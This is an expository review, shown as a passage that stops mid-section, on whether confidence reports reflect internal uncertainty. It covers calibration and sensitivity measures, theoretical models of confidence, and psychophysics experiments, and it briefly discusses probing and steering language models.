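# Do confidence reports reveal internal uncertainty? Evidence from brains, behaviour and language models

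## What confidence and uncertainty are, and how reports are scored

Confidence is a decision-maker's estimate of how likely its decision is to be correct. People express it as a rating or a percentage, trained animals express it through their behaviour around a choice, and language models give a number when asked. Psychologists and neuroscientists often treat these reports as measurements, taking a low rating to mean that the information inside the system was poor. Whether they are right is an empirical question, and answering it requires a few distinctions that everyday language blurs.

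### One decision, taken apart

Suppose a person looks at a faint striped patch (a grating) and has to say whether it tilts left or right of vertical. The stimulus is the patch's true orientation. The person's visual system receives a noisy measurement of it, which varies from one showing to the next even if the patch stays the same. The person uses this internal evidence to make a choice, left or right. The evidence fits a range of orientations, some better than others, and the width of that range is the internal uncertainty. Confidence is the person's own internal estimate of the probability that the choice is correct. The confidence report is the response the person gives, such as a 3 on a four-point scale or a bet.

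Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses "confidence" for belief in the success of one's own decision or action, and "certainty" and "uncertainty" for degrees of belief about everything else. For example, suppose the noise in the evidence has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and all orientations were equally probable beforehand. If the evidence puts the grating 6 degrees left of vertical, "left" is correct with a probability of 99.9%. If the evidence puts it 1 degree left, the probability is only 69%. The uncertainty about the orientation is the same in both cases, but the confidence differs because the evidence lies at a different distance from the boundary between left and right. Confidence also requires a choice, even if only a hypothetical one, whereas a person can be uncertain about the orientation without having any decision in mind.

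Some experiments ask for an estimate, such as an exact angle, instead of a choice between two options. The probability that such an estimate is exactly right is zero, so confidence has to mean the probability that the truth lies within some margin of the answer, say 5 degrees. Confidence and uncertainty are nearly the same in these tasks, so they are especially easy to confuse.

The grating is an example of sensory uncertainty, which is imprecision in the information from the senses. Memory uncertainty is imprecision in what a person can retrieve. Someone trying to recall the year of Shakespeare's birth may find that several years in and around the 1560s seem possible. Movement uncertainty is imprecision in a person's own actions. For example, rapid pointing movements at the same target land in slightly different places. Fleming notes that people allow for this scatter and change their movements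 to avoid risky ones, but that this does not yet show that they use the same information when they judge their own performance.

### What an ideal report would look like

In the simplest version of the task there are two possible stimuli, equally frequent. One of them produces internal evidence x with an average of +m and the other produces evidence with an average of −m, and in both cases the evidence has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The best rule is to choose the first stimulus when x is above zero and the second when x is below. To find the probability that this choice is correct, compare how probable the evidence x is under each stimulus. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities simplifies to exp(2mx/s²), and turning that ratio into a probability gives

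$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2m|x|/s^2}}$$

Now let m = 1 and x = 0.5. The probability is 0.73 when s = 1 but only 0.56 when s = 2, although x is the same. An ideal observer would report these probabilities as its confidence. An observer who ignores s and bases confidence only on the size of x would report the same confidence both times. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested which observer people's confidence ratings resemble. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, add the possibility that people use visible cues to uncertainty in the stimulus.

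An observer who ignores s and judges confidence by the size of x becomes more confident as noise makes their decisions less accurate. More noise pushes the evidence across the boundary more often, but it also pushes the evidence further from the boundary on average. With m = 1, raising s from 1 to 2 cuts accuracy from 84% to 69%, while the average size of x grows from 1.17 to 1.79. As long as s stays fixed, though, this observer and the ideal one rank all their decisions in the same order of confidence. An experiment with a single noise level therefore can't tell them apart by the order of their ratings, however many trials it has.

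### Three senses of "readout"

In its weak version, the claim that a confidence report is a readout of internal uncertainty means that the report *tracks* the uncertainty, or varies with it. In the example above, confidence would fall when s rises and x stays the same. Reports that stayed flat or rose as the internal information became less precise would refute this version. The cleanest test repeats the same stimulus and relies on natural variation in the internal noise. If the experimenter instead makes the grating fainter, a person can follow a rule like "faint patch, low rating", and the reports will fall at the right moments without drawing on the precision of the internal evidence.

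A report can track uncertainty without depending on it. Tiredness might make someone's vision noisier and also, by a separate route, make them rate everything lower. *Causal dependence* is the stronger claim that changing the internal uncertainty signal changes the report. Testing this requires an intervention, such as stimulating or silencing the neurons that carry the signal or, in a language model, adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity (steering). If the signal changes and the report doesn't, the claim is false for that signal. A negative result is convincing only if there is good evidence that the intervention changed the uncertainty signal.

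*Exclusive dependence* is a much stronger claim. It requires that only the internal uncertainty signal and the decision affect the report, where the decision includes how far the evidence lay from the boundary. Any other factor that shifts reports while these stay constant refutes it. Personality could be one such factor. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a subject who performs reasonably well but rates every trial as low confidence because of a shy or humble personality. Probably no report that people give on a scale meets the standard of exclusive dependence, but this doesn't refute the weaker claims, because a report affected by other factors can still respond to internal uncertainty.

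### Reports without words

Animals can't fill in a rating scale, but Kepecs and Mainen (2012) argue in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* that their behaviour can be used to measure confidence, provided they have learned a suitable decision task. For example, the subject can bet on the choice it has just made. The best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probability of being right, so bets reflect appetite for risk as well as confidence.

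Rats can do a version of this using waiting time. After the rat chooses, the reward for a correct answer arrives after a random delay and a wrong answer brings nothing, so a long wait is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right. The task is useful because the best waiting time depends on only one belief, the probability that the chosen option is correct, which is the definition of confidence.

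Opt-out tasks, in which the animal can decline the decision, usually for a smaller but certain reward, are harder to interpret. Fleming calls them ambiguous because an animal could solve them using only its uncertainty about the stimulus, without evaluating any choice of its own, and it is hard to tell from behaviour or neural data whether it is doing so. This ambiguity may not matter much for whether behaviour tracks internal uncertainty, but it matters a great deal for whether the animal has confidence in the sense defined above.

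### Calibration and sensitivity

Most studies have no direct access to internal uncertainty. They have decisions, reports and the right answers, so they score the reports against correctness.

Calibration is agreement between the stated level of confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level: of all answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual score is the expected calibration error, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give in its standard form. Sort all N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of answers in it, n_b:

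$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A perfect score is zero. In a contrived example from Fleming and Lau, a subject answers 60% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly. She gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. With a separate bin for each rating, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the correct answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones. The weighted average is 0.38, which is very poor. The choice of bins matters, since putting both ratings in one wide bin would give 0.26. Yet her ratings distinguish every wrong answer from every correct one.

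Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. Fleming and Lau's subject scores 1, the maximum, and random ratings score 0.5.

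Each point on the curve depends on a confidence criterion, the level above which a rating counts as "high". The point plots the share of correct decisions rated above the criterion against the share of wrong decisions rated above it. For example, 80% of the correct decisions and 40% of the wrong ones might pass. Moving the criterion up and down the scale gives the other points. If the scale has only two levels of confidence, there is only one such point. Straight lines join it to the bottom-left and top-right corners, and the area under them in this example is 0.70.

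Suppose someone says "70%" after every answer and is right 70% of the time. Their calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But their AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie. The reports never vary, so they can't track anything that varies from one decision to the next, including which answers are wrong. The person needs only a rough memory of past test results to produce them. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't establish a readout in even the weakest sense.

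A good AUROC doesn't show that a report reflects internal uncertainty either. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A method that always reported the average accuracy got a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, as in the example above. A second method reported how easy each question was, regardless of the answer, so it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It still got a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. An outsider who knows which questions are hard can therefore do very well on both scores without access to what happened inside the system that answered.

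The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau's subject gets 0.262. She would have got a better score, 0.24, by saying "60%" every time, even though identical ratings can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A Brier score is therefore weak evidence about readout unless its components are reported too.

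### Bias and task difficulty

The overall tendency to give high or low ratings is a separate property. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) measures it as average confidence. On a percentage scale, we can compare this average with accuracy. The subject above averages 86% confidence at 60% accuracy, so she is overconfident by 26 points. We can't make this comparison on a scale from 1 to 4, because a 4 has no fixed meaning outside the experiment. Two people with equally precise information may give different ratings because they have different criteria for calling themselves sure.

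This tendency slightly affects the AUROC, although in theory it shouldn't. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to push them towards the top or the bottom of the scale, the AUROC was about half a standard deviation higher for the high-confidence version. Task difficulty affects the AUROC much more. Across three datasets, it rose by more than two standard deviations, on average, from the hardest to the easiest conditions, so a difference in AUROC between two groups may only mean that one of them found the task easier.

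Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person tells the two stimuli apart. It is the distance between the two averages in units of noise (2m/s in the example with two Gaussians). Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal rater would have produced the person's confidence ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 for someone whose ratings are as informative as their performance allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence is lost between decision and rating.

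Rahnev, however, warns against taking a ratio below 1 as proof of lost signal, because mixing several difficulty levels can also change the ratio, as can a confidence criterion that varies from trial to trial. He tested 17 measures, found none that was good in every respect, and still recommends the ratio as the default. The ratio also measures stable differences between people poorly. Even with 400 trials per person per day, its reliability from one day to another was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect.

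### Decoders

Every score so far compares a report with the right answer, without measuring the uncertainty itself. To measure it more directly, researchers train a decoder, a statistical model that predicts some variable from recorded activity. For example, a decoder can use brain scans of the visual cortex to estimate the orientation of the grating and how spread out that estimate is. The spread serves as a stand-in for the person's internal uncertainty on that trial. Researchers apply the same method to the internal activity of language models, where they usually call the decoder a probe.

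A successful decoder shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the rest of the system uses it. For example, a flexible enough decoder could extract an estimate of visual confidence from the retina, since everything a person sees passes through it, but nobody thinks people judge their own answers there.

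## Theories of how a confidence report is produced

Whether confidence reports draw on information about uncertainty depends on how the brain produces them. Researchers disagree mainly about what confidence is based on besides the evidence behind the choice. Proposed models include an estimate of how noisy that evidence was, evidence that arrived later, or the choice itself.

### Distance from the criterion

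In the simplest model, the first-order account, a single internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence. In the grating task, this signal is the internal evidence x, with positive values indicating a rightward tilt. The person chooses by comparing x, the decision variable, with a criterion, here zero. Confidence depends on how far x lies from that criterion. On a two-level scale, the person reports high confidence if this distance exceeds a confidence criterion.

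When a task produces two signals, "distance" can be defined in different ways. Aitchison and colleagues considered several rules for computing confidence in a task where people say which of two intervals contained a visual target. Suppose the signals from the two intervals are 2 and 5 on one trial and 4 and 5 on another, and the person picks the second interval both times. If confidence is the difference between the signals, it is 3 on the first trial and 1 on the second. If confidence is the signal from the chosen interval alone, it is 5 on both trials, even though the second decision was much closer. Using only the chosen signal is an extreme form of positive evidence bias, the tendency to weigh evidence for the chosen option more than evidence against it.

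Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, formalise the first-order account by converting the decision variable x into the probability that the choice is correct. This probability can't fall below 50%, because whenever x favours the other answer, the person gives that answer instead. But people often notice their own mistakes right after making them, which means their confidence in the choice has dropped below 50%. So the simplest first-order account can't be a complete theory, although many ordinary ratings might come from x alone.

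The account also implies an upper limit on metacognitive sensitivity. If confidence is based only on the information used for the choice, the ratio meta-d′/d′ shouldn't exceed 1. Fleming and Daw write that they routinely see higher ratios. This is weaker evidence against the account than error detection is, because Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure, suggested that such ratios may come from estimation error or from criteria that vary between trials.

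### A distribution reduced to one number

The Bayesian account concerns the computation and is compatible with a single signal behind choice and confidence. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, distinguish two things that people call confidence. "Distributional confidence" is implicit in a probability distribution over everything the stimulus might be. "Summary confidence" is a single number that the brain derives from that distribution in a step they call "confidence readout", much as a statistician calculates a standard deviation from data.

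Suppose that, given the evidence, the grating is tilted 3 degrees left with probability 0.1, 1 degree left with probability 0.2, 1 degree right with probability 0.4 and 3 degrees right with probability 0.3. The probabilities on the right add up to 0.7, so the best choice is "right" and confidence is 70%. An equivalent method is to take the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, which is about 0.85. Its sign gives the choice and its size gives the confidence.

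Now suppose the distribution puts 0.7 on 1 degree right and 0.3 on 1 degree left. The choice is again "right" with 70% confidence, but the standard deviation of the distribution has fallen from 1.9 degrees to 0.9. So even a perfect Bayesian confidence report doesn't reveal the internal uncertainty on its own. Meyniel and colleagues describe a different readout that would report the precision of the distribution whichever way the grating leans, but this wouldn't be confidence in the choice.

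The account by Meyniel and colleagues is normative, meaning that it describes how the brain should derive confidence. People allow for uncertainty in some tasks, such as combining vision and touch, so the brain must represent it somehow. But Meyniel and colleagues concede that the brain might store only a mean and a variance, and that theories in which neurons represent whole distributions had not yet been confirmed empirically when they wrote.

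An experimenter can test the account by looking for reports that change while the probability of being correct stays the same. For example, if the best of three options has a probability of 50%, Bayesian confidence is 50% whether the other two have 49% and 1% or 25% each. People might naturally feel less sure in the first case, where there is a close rival, but that difference would contradict the theory. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* reports evidence against the theory in tasks of this kind, but describes the behavioural evidence overall as mixed.

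However, a violation doesn't show that people ignore their uncertainty. Xue (2024) points out that the hypothesis also assumes that people know the structure of the task and compute correctly. Someone for whom either assumption is false could still use their internal uncertainty, just not optimally. Agreement with Bayesian predictions is also hard to interpret. In simulations of 100 participants, *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* fitted a simple formula to the true probability of being correct. The formula's output correlated with that probability at 0.99, so a brain using it would look Bayesian in almost any experiment.

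### Evidence that arrives after the choice

In post-decision accounts, evidence can accumulate between the choice and the rating, so the decision variable has a different value when the person rates confidence than when they chose. Fleming and Daw's simple version adds a second noisy sample of the stimulus to the first and computes the probability of being correct from the total.

For example, suppose the two stimuli produce average evidence of +1 and −1, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The first sample is 0.3, so the person answers "right" with 65% confidence. If the next sample is 0.8, the total is 1.1 and confidence rises to 90%. If it is −0.8 instead, the total is −0.5 and confidence in "right" drops to 27%. The person now believes they made a mistake and would switch if the task let them. The same mechanism explains changes of mind, ratings below 50% and ratios of meta-d′ to d′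 above 1.

Confidence can also depend on how long evidence accumulates. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* compared models with and without this time cue. In data where confidence on errors rose as the stimulus became easier to discriminate, a model without the cue predicted a rise that was too shallow, while a version with the cue came much closer to the data.

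If post-decision evidence explains error detection, people should detect fewer errors when no further evidence is available, including evidence the brain is still processing. The timing of error signals is a problem for this account, because scalp electrodes record one such signal, the error-related negativity, at around the moment of the wrong response. Fleming and Daw think that a single process of accumulating evidence may be too slow to detect errors this quickly, and that the brain may gather evidence against the response in parallel.

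Post-decision evidence also makes it harder to compare reports with brain recordings. A rating that reflects what a person knew half a second after choosing may disagree with the uncertainty that a decoder estimates from brain activity during the choice, even if the rating accurately reflects the person's uncertainty when they gave it.

### Inferring one's own performance

In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, people judge their own decisions as they would judge someone else's. For example, an actor might decide which way a stimulus moves while a rater judges how likely the actor is to be right. Each sees the stimulus with their own noise. The rater can't see the actor's evidence but sees the response and has some idea of how reliable the actor is. Fleming and Daw propose that one person fills both roles, using one internal variable to choose and a partly separate one to evaluate the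 choice.

Call the true direction d, the choice a and the confidence variable x_conf. The calculation is

$$P(d \mid x_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(d \mid x_{\text{conf}})\; P(a \mid x_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

where confidence is the probability that d matches a. The second factor on the right is what sets the account apart, because it treats the choice as evidence about the stimulus.

Suppose the stimuli and noise are as before, and the samples behind choice and confidence have independent noise. The actor is correct 84% of the time, so a "right" response alone makes "right" about 5.3 times as probable as "left". If x_conf is 0, it favours neither side, so confidence in the response is 84%. If x_conf is −1, it favours "left" by a factor of 7.4. Combining this with the response gives 42% confidence in "right", so the person suspects an error, but less strongly than they would from x_conf alone.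 In practice the two samples probably share some noise, which makes the response less informative. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations with correlated samples, confidence at a neutral x_conf was about 70%.

Error detection requires the two variables to differ. Fleming and Daw's simulations detected most errors when the confidence variable was precise and only weakly correlated with the decision variable. If the two variables are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, they are the same on every trial, so the second-order model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

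This flexibility makes the account hard to refute by fitting it to ratings, since it can reproduce whatever the simpler models reproduce. Its most distinctive prediction is that making a choice affects confidence, because people who rate after choosing can use their own choice as extra evidence. Their ratings should therefore separate right from wrong choices better, and be lower on average, than ratings given before choosing. A reliable finding that choosing makes no difference, in a task where the two variables are only loosely coupled, would count against the account.

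Fleming and Daw compare their simulations with an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who rated their confidence after deciding had higher metacognitive sensitivity than those who rated it before. Their average confidence was also lower, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found better metacognitive efficiency in two experiments when information about the response was available, but lower confidence in only one of them. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported than the drop in confidence. But people who rate their confidence after a choice often do so later, so unless an experiment controls for time, additional evidence could also explain the improvement.

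### Uncertainty about uncertainty

Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2023), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, keep the decision variable of the first-order account but add a second stage. Their model, CASANDRE, takes the distance between the decision variable V_d and its criterion C_d and divides it by the person's estimate of the noise in the decision variable:

$$V_c = \frac{|V_d - C_d|}{\hat{\sigma}_d}$$

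The person reports high confidence if V_c passes the confidence criterion. Suppose the distance is 2 and the confidence criterion is 1.5. If the estimated uncertainty is 1, V_c is 2 and the report is "high". If the estimate is 2, V_c is 1 and the report is "low". The choice is the same either way because it depends only on which side of C_d the decision variable falls. If the person is unbiased and considers all tilts equally likely beforehand, a V_c of 2 corresponds to a 98% probability of being correct, and a V_c of 1 to 84%.

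The estimate might differ between two trials because the evidence was noisier on one of them or because the person misjudged the noise. CASANDRE assumes that the estimate is right on average but varies from trial to trial. *Meta-uncertainty* is the size of this variation. Suppose the true uncertainty is 1 and the criterion is still 1.5. The person should give a low rating to evidence at a distance of 0.5, but will give a high one if the estimate falls below 1/3. Evidence at a distance of 3 should get a high rating, but an estimate above 2 makes the rating low. High meta-uncertainty therefore produces too many confident reports on hard decisions and too few on easy ones.

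If the model is right, confidence reports depend directly on an estimate of internal uncertainty and only indirectly on the uncertainty itself. Reports would track the uncertainty on average, but two trials with identical evidence and identical noise could get different ratings. Reports would therefore fail the standard of exclusive dependence even in someone whose ratings were unaffected by shyness, tiredness or other outside influences.

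Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested the two additions on choices and ratings that Adler and Ma had collected from 19 people. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Dividing the distance by uncertainty gave a better score than using the raw distance for all 19 people, by a median of 1,179.5 points. Adding meta-uncertainty improved everyone's score further, by a median of 285.2 points. Both differences are large, but the gratings varied in contrast, so people may have relied on this visible cue.

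The model also predicts higher meta-uncertainty in experiments that mix more levels of noise. With only one level, an ideal observer would learn it and have no meta-uncertainty. Boundy-Singer and colleagues found the predicted increase across six experiments with 160 people and 243,000 trials, and consider it arguably their strongest evidence. But the experiments also differed in their stimuli and design, so something other than the number of levels may have contributed.

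Meta-uncertainty seems to be a fairly stable trait. Among 14 people who did the same task twice about a month apart, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.78. The estimate depends somewhat on how people use the rating scale. When Boundy-Singer and colleagues recoded the same ratings more conservatively, the estimates rose by 47% on average, although the median change was zero.

CASANDRE cannot produce confidence below 50%, because V_c can't be negative. Its designers accept that a model with separate evidence for choice and confidence may be appropriate when people learn more after choosing, but otherwise consider it needlessly complex.

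Boundy-Singer and colleagues also argue that confidence estimates how likely a person would be to make the same choice again, rather than how likely the choice is to be correct. The two probabilities are equal for an unbiased person with two options, but they differ when the person is biased. For example, someone whose criterion has shifted 3 degrees to the right, and whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, will call a grating tilted 1 degree right "left" about 98% of the time. Their model, CASANDRE, predicts high confidence in this consistent mistake, and they cite experiments in which average confidence did follow consistency when a manipulation biased people's choices. The same formula can describe decisions with no correct answer, and *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* applies it to choices between a lottery and a safe option.

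### The folded X-pattern

Researchers have often looked for confidence in the brain by working out how Bayesian confidence should behave and then searching for neural activity that behaves the same way. The best-known signature of Bayesian confidence is the folded X-pattern, in which confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls on errors.

Confidence on errors falls as the stimulus gets stronger because noise rarely pushes the evidence from a strong stimulus far onto the wrong side of the criterion. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0.5 for a weak stimulus and 2 for a strong one. From the weak stimulus to the strong one, the average distance from the criterion grows from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct trials and shrinks from 0.64 to 0.37 on errors.

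Any confidence that grows with distance will therefore show the folded X-pattern, whether or not it is a probability. Fleming and Daw found the pattern in their first-order, post-decision and second-order models. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* found it in 60 people and in all seven of the rules for computing confidence that it compared, only one of which was Bayesian. The pattern is thus not sufficient evidence of Bayesian confidence.

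The folded X-pattern isn't a necessary signature of confidence either. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver in heavy rain trying to see whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has an impression of the colour and can also see that the rain makes that impression unreliable. An optimal observer would use both pieces of information. When they simulated observers with reliable information about how discriminable each stimulus was, confidence rose with discriminability on errors as well as on correct trials. They call this the double increase pattern.

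The formula for the ideal observer in the two-Gaussian task shows why. When an error falls at the average distance given above for each stimulus, an observer who knows that the stimulus is weak has a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.5 × 0.64)), or 65%. An observer who knows that it is strong has a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 2 × 0.37)), or 81%. Confidence is higher in the second case because evidence from a strong stimulus is more reliable, which more than makes up for the weaker evidence for the wrong answer.

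Adler and Ma (2018) found another exception to these signatures. In some tasks the categories overlap, so a stimulus typical of category A occasionally belongs to category B. A person can then see the stimulus clearly, have good reason to answer "A", and be wrong. Rausch and Zehetleitner report that Adler and Ma showed that Bayesian confidence on errors need not fall in such tasks.

Another proposed signature is that confidence averages exactly 75% when the stimulus favours neither side. If all tilts are equally probable beforehand, the probability of "right" computed for a neutral stimulus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person picks the more probable side, so confidence is evenly distributed between 50% and 100%. But Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulations gave other averages when stimulus strength took only a few fixed values, as it does in most experiments.

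Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, produced both patterns in the same people. Their first experiment varied the contrast of a grating and, separately, how far it was tilted from the boundary between the two answers. Larger tilts gave the folded X-pattern, with confidence on errors falling by an average of 0.05 points per step on a four-point scale. Higher contrast gave the double increase, with confidence on errors rising by 0.15 points per step. A smaller experiment with moving dots found effects in the same directions, but the effects on errors weren't significant. A natural explanation is that people can see when contrast is high and know that this makes the task easier. If so, a neuroscientist who required a confidence signal to show the folded X-pattern would have wrongly rejected one that matched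 these people's confidence.

### What a dissociation can show

Since such signatures can't identify the computation, much of the evidence comes from dissociations, in which confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, or the reverse. How much we can infer from a dissociation depends on which aspect of confidence changed.

A shift in average confidence is weak evidence about what happened to the uncertainty signal. If a drug raises people's average confidence without changing their accuracy, it may have only lowered their confidence criterion. In the CASANDRE example, lowering the criterion from 1.5 to 0.9 turns the "low" report into a "high" one with no change in the evidence or the estimate of uncertainty. Alternatively, the drug might have changed what people believe about their own reliability. Fleming and Daw kept the simulated signals and choices the same, varied only the noise levels assumed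 in computing confidence, and produced a range of over- and underconfidence.

A change in metacognitive sensitivity is more informative. Moving the criterion changes how many decisions count as "high confidence" but not how decisions are ranked by confidence. If sensitivity falls while accuracy stays constant, the ranking has become worse, so the information behind the reports or the way people use it has changed. In CASANDRE, the cause could be a noisier estimate of uncertainty. In the second-order model, it could be a noisier confidence variable, or one that is just as precise as before but more correlated with the decision variable, which makes errors harder to notice.

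Two conditions with equal accuracy may differ in internal uncertainty. A grating tilted 2 degrees from vertical, seen with noise of 2 degrees, gives 84% correct answers. So does a grating tilted 4 degrees and seen with noise of 4 degrees, although the uncertainty about its tilt is twice as large. The models predict different confidence reports for this pair. Someone who uses the raw distance from vertical will be more confident about the 4-degree grating, because the average distance doubles. Someone who divides that distance by the noise will be equally confident about both. Someone who reports the precision of the evidence, rather than the probability of being correct, will be less confident about the 4-degree grating. Lower confidence at equal accuracy may thus mean that the report tracks internal uncertainty quite faithfully. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence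 reports* points out that any test of whether people use their uncertainty must therefore vary the reliability of the stimulus as well as its value.

Xue and colleagues' first experiment included a similar comparison. People judged faint gratings with a large tilt more accurately than high-contrast gratings with a small tilt, but were less confident about them. They seemed to give too much weight to the quality of the image. This imbalance need not come from a separate system for confidence, because a similar one appeared in artificial neural networks that Xue and colleagues trained on the task. Contrast affected the networks' confidence more than tilt did, but affected their accuracy less, even though their confidence was simply the distance of their single output from zero. This rule can therefore explain the imbalance, but it can't explain why people became more confident in their errors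 as contrast increased, since the networks became less confident in theirs.

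## Behavioural experiments on sensory uncertainty

People usually become less sure of what they saw when an image gets fainter, but they may only be responding to the visible drop in quality. More informative experiments either remove that clue or test whether people adjust their confidence by the right amount.

### Choosing the clearer of two images

Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, showed 12 people two gratings at a time, each under a layer of random pixel noise. People picked the grating they felt more confident about and then said whether it tilted left or right. Both images had the same contrast and the same average amount of noise, so people couldn't use those to judge which was clearer. But by chance, the noise hid the tilt more in one image than in the other. Someone who could sense this would pick the clearer image and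 make fewer mistakes.

On some trials, unknown to the participants, the second image was a flipped copy of the first, so the two looked different but were equally ambiguous, and choosing between them gave no advantage. People were more accurate when the images differed in ambiguity (p = 0.0004). In a second experiment, with 8 people, Barthelmé and Mamassian controlled the ambiguity of each image directly, and people chose the clearer one more often as the difference grew. Four people who told the letters T and X apart showed the same pattern.

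The participants evidently had some information about how ambiguous each image was. But both images in a pair had the same noise level, so someone who judged ambiguity only by each image's distance from the boundary between the two answers would have chosen just as well.

People didn't seem to make full use of that distance either. Barthelmé and Mamassian compared two rules for predicting which image a person would pick. The ideal rule picks the image whose matches to the left-tilted and right-tilted patterns differ more. A simpler rule picks the image with the single best match to either pattern. The simpler rule, a form of positive evidence bias, predicted people's choices better.

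### Adjusting for reliability

Testing whether people take sensory noise into account requires varying it, as Adler and Ma did in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*. In their main experiment, 11 people each completed 4,320 test trials. A grating or an ellipse appeared for 50 milliseconds, at one of six levels of contrast or elongation. People assigned it to one of two categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 with a single button press.

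In one task, stimuli in the first category tilted mostly left and those in the second mostly right. In the other task, both categories were centred on horizontal, but the tilts had a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the first category and 12 degrees in the second. The second task is especially useful because even the best choice depends on the noise in the observer's vision. If a stimulus appears tilted by 7 degrees, the wide category has a 76% probability of being correct for an observer with noiseless vision. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a stimulus from the narrow category could easily appear tilted that far, and the narrow category becomes slightly more probable than the wide one, at 56%. An observer who ignores the noise would give the same answer with the same confidence in both cases.

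People adjust for reliability. A model of an observer who ignores it fitted their responses poorly. The Bayesian model scored 2,265 points better on cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts trials left out of the fitting. Adler and Ma regard a difference of more than 5 points as very strong evidence.

However, two simpler models beat the Bayesian one by 1,398 and 1,167 points, even after Adler and Ma improved the Bayesian model by adding noise to its decisions. In the simpler models, the boundaries between responses shift as a linear or quadratic function of sensory noise, and the observer never calculates a probability. The Bayesian model still lost to the quadratic model by 768 points when Adler and Ma let its observer have wrong beliefs about the spread of the categories, and by 362 when they let the observer have wrong beliefs about its own sensory noise.

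Aitchison and colleagues found that confidence looked more Bayesian when people gave their choice and their rating as separate responses. Adler and Ma collected the two responses separately in another experiment, this time with feedback on whether choices were correct, and got much the same ranking of models as before. They accept that one could still call the behaviour "approximately Bayesian", since the simpler models' boundaries are quite close to the Bayesian ones. Every successful model used the noise, which matters more for the question of readout than this label does.

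The results are harder to reconcile with positive evidence bias. In the second task, people who chose the wide category became steadily more confident as the tilt of the stimulus increased. If they had considered only how well the stimulus fit that category, they should have become less confident, because more strongly tilted stimuli are less typical of it. Adler and Ma leave open why their results differ from those of studies that support the bias.

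West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, gave 8 people similar visual and auditory tasks, varying the contrast of gratings and the intensity of tones. In both senses, confidence depended on the noise, and models that scale the evidence by the noise again outperformed Bayesian ones. The best model used the same kind of computation for both senses but needed separate settings for each.

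The obvious weakness of these experiments is that people could see the contrast and hear the intensity. Adler and Ma gave no feedback on individual test trials in their main experiment, so people couldn't use such feedback to learn how accurate they were at each contrast. But everyday experience of faint sights and sounds might be enough to produce roughly the right adjustment.

### Telling people how hard the task is

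If confidence is the probability of being correct, people should also use what an experimenter tells them about the difficulty. When we measure evidence in units of noise, the log odds that a choice is correct equal d′ times the distance of the evidence from the decision boundary. At a distance of 1, a choice has an 88% chance of being correct in an easy condition (d′ = 2) but only a 62% chance in a hard one (d′ = 0.5). To report high confidence only when the chance of being correct is at least 73%, a person must therefore set the confidence criterion at a distance of 0.5 in the easy condition and 2 in the hard one.

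In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) examined whether people do this. In each of three experiments, 20 people judged whether gratings tilted left or right at three levels of contrast. They gave their confidence as a percentage from 50 to 100, and a points system rewarded accurate percentages. The experiments differed in how much people knew about the difficulty.

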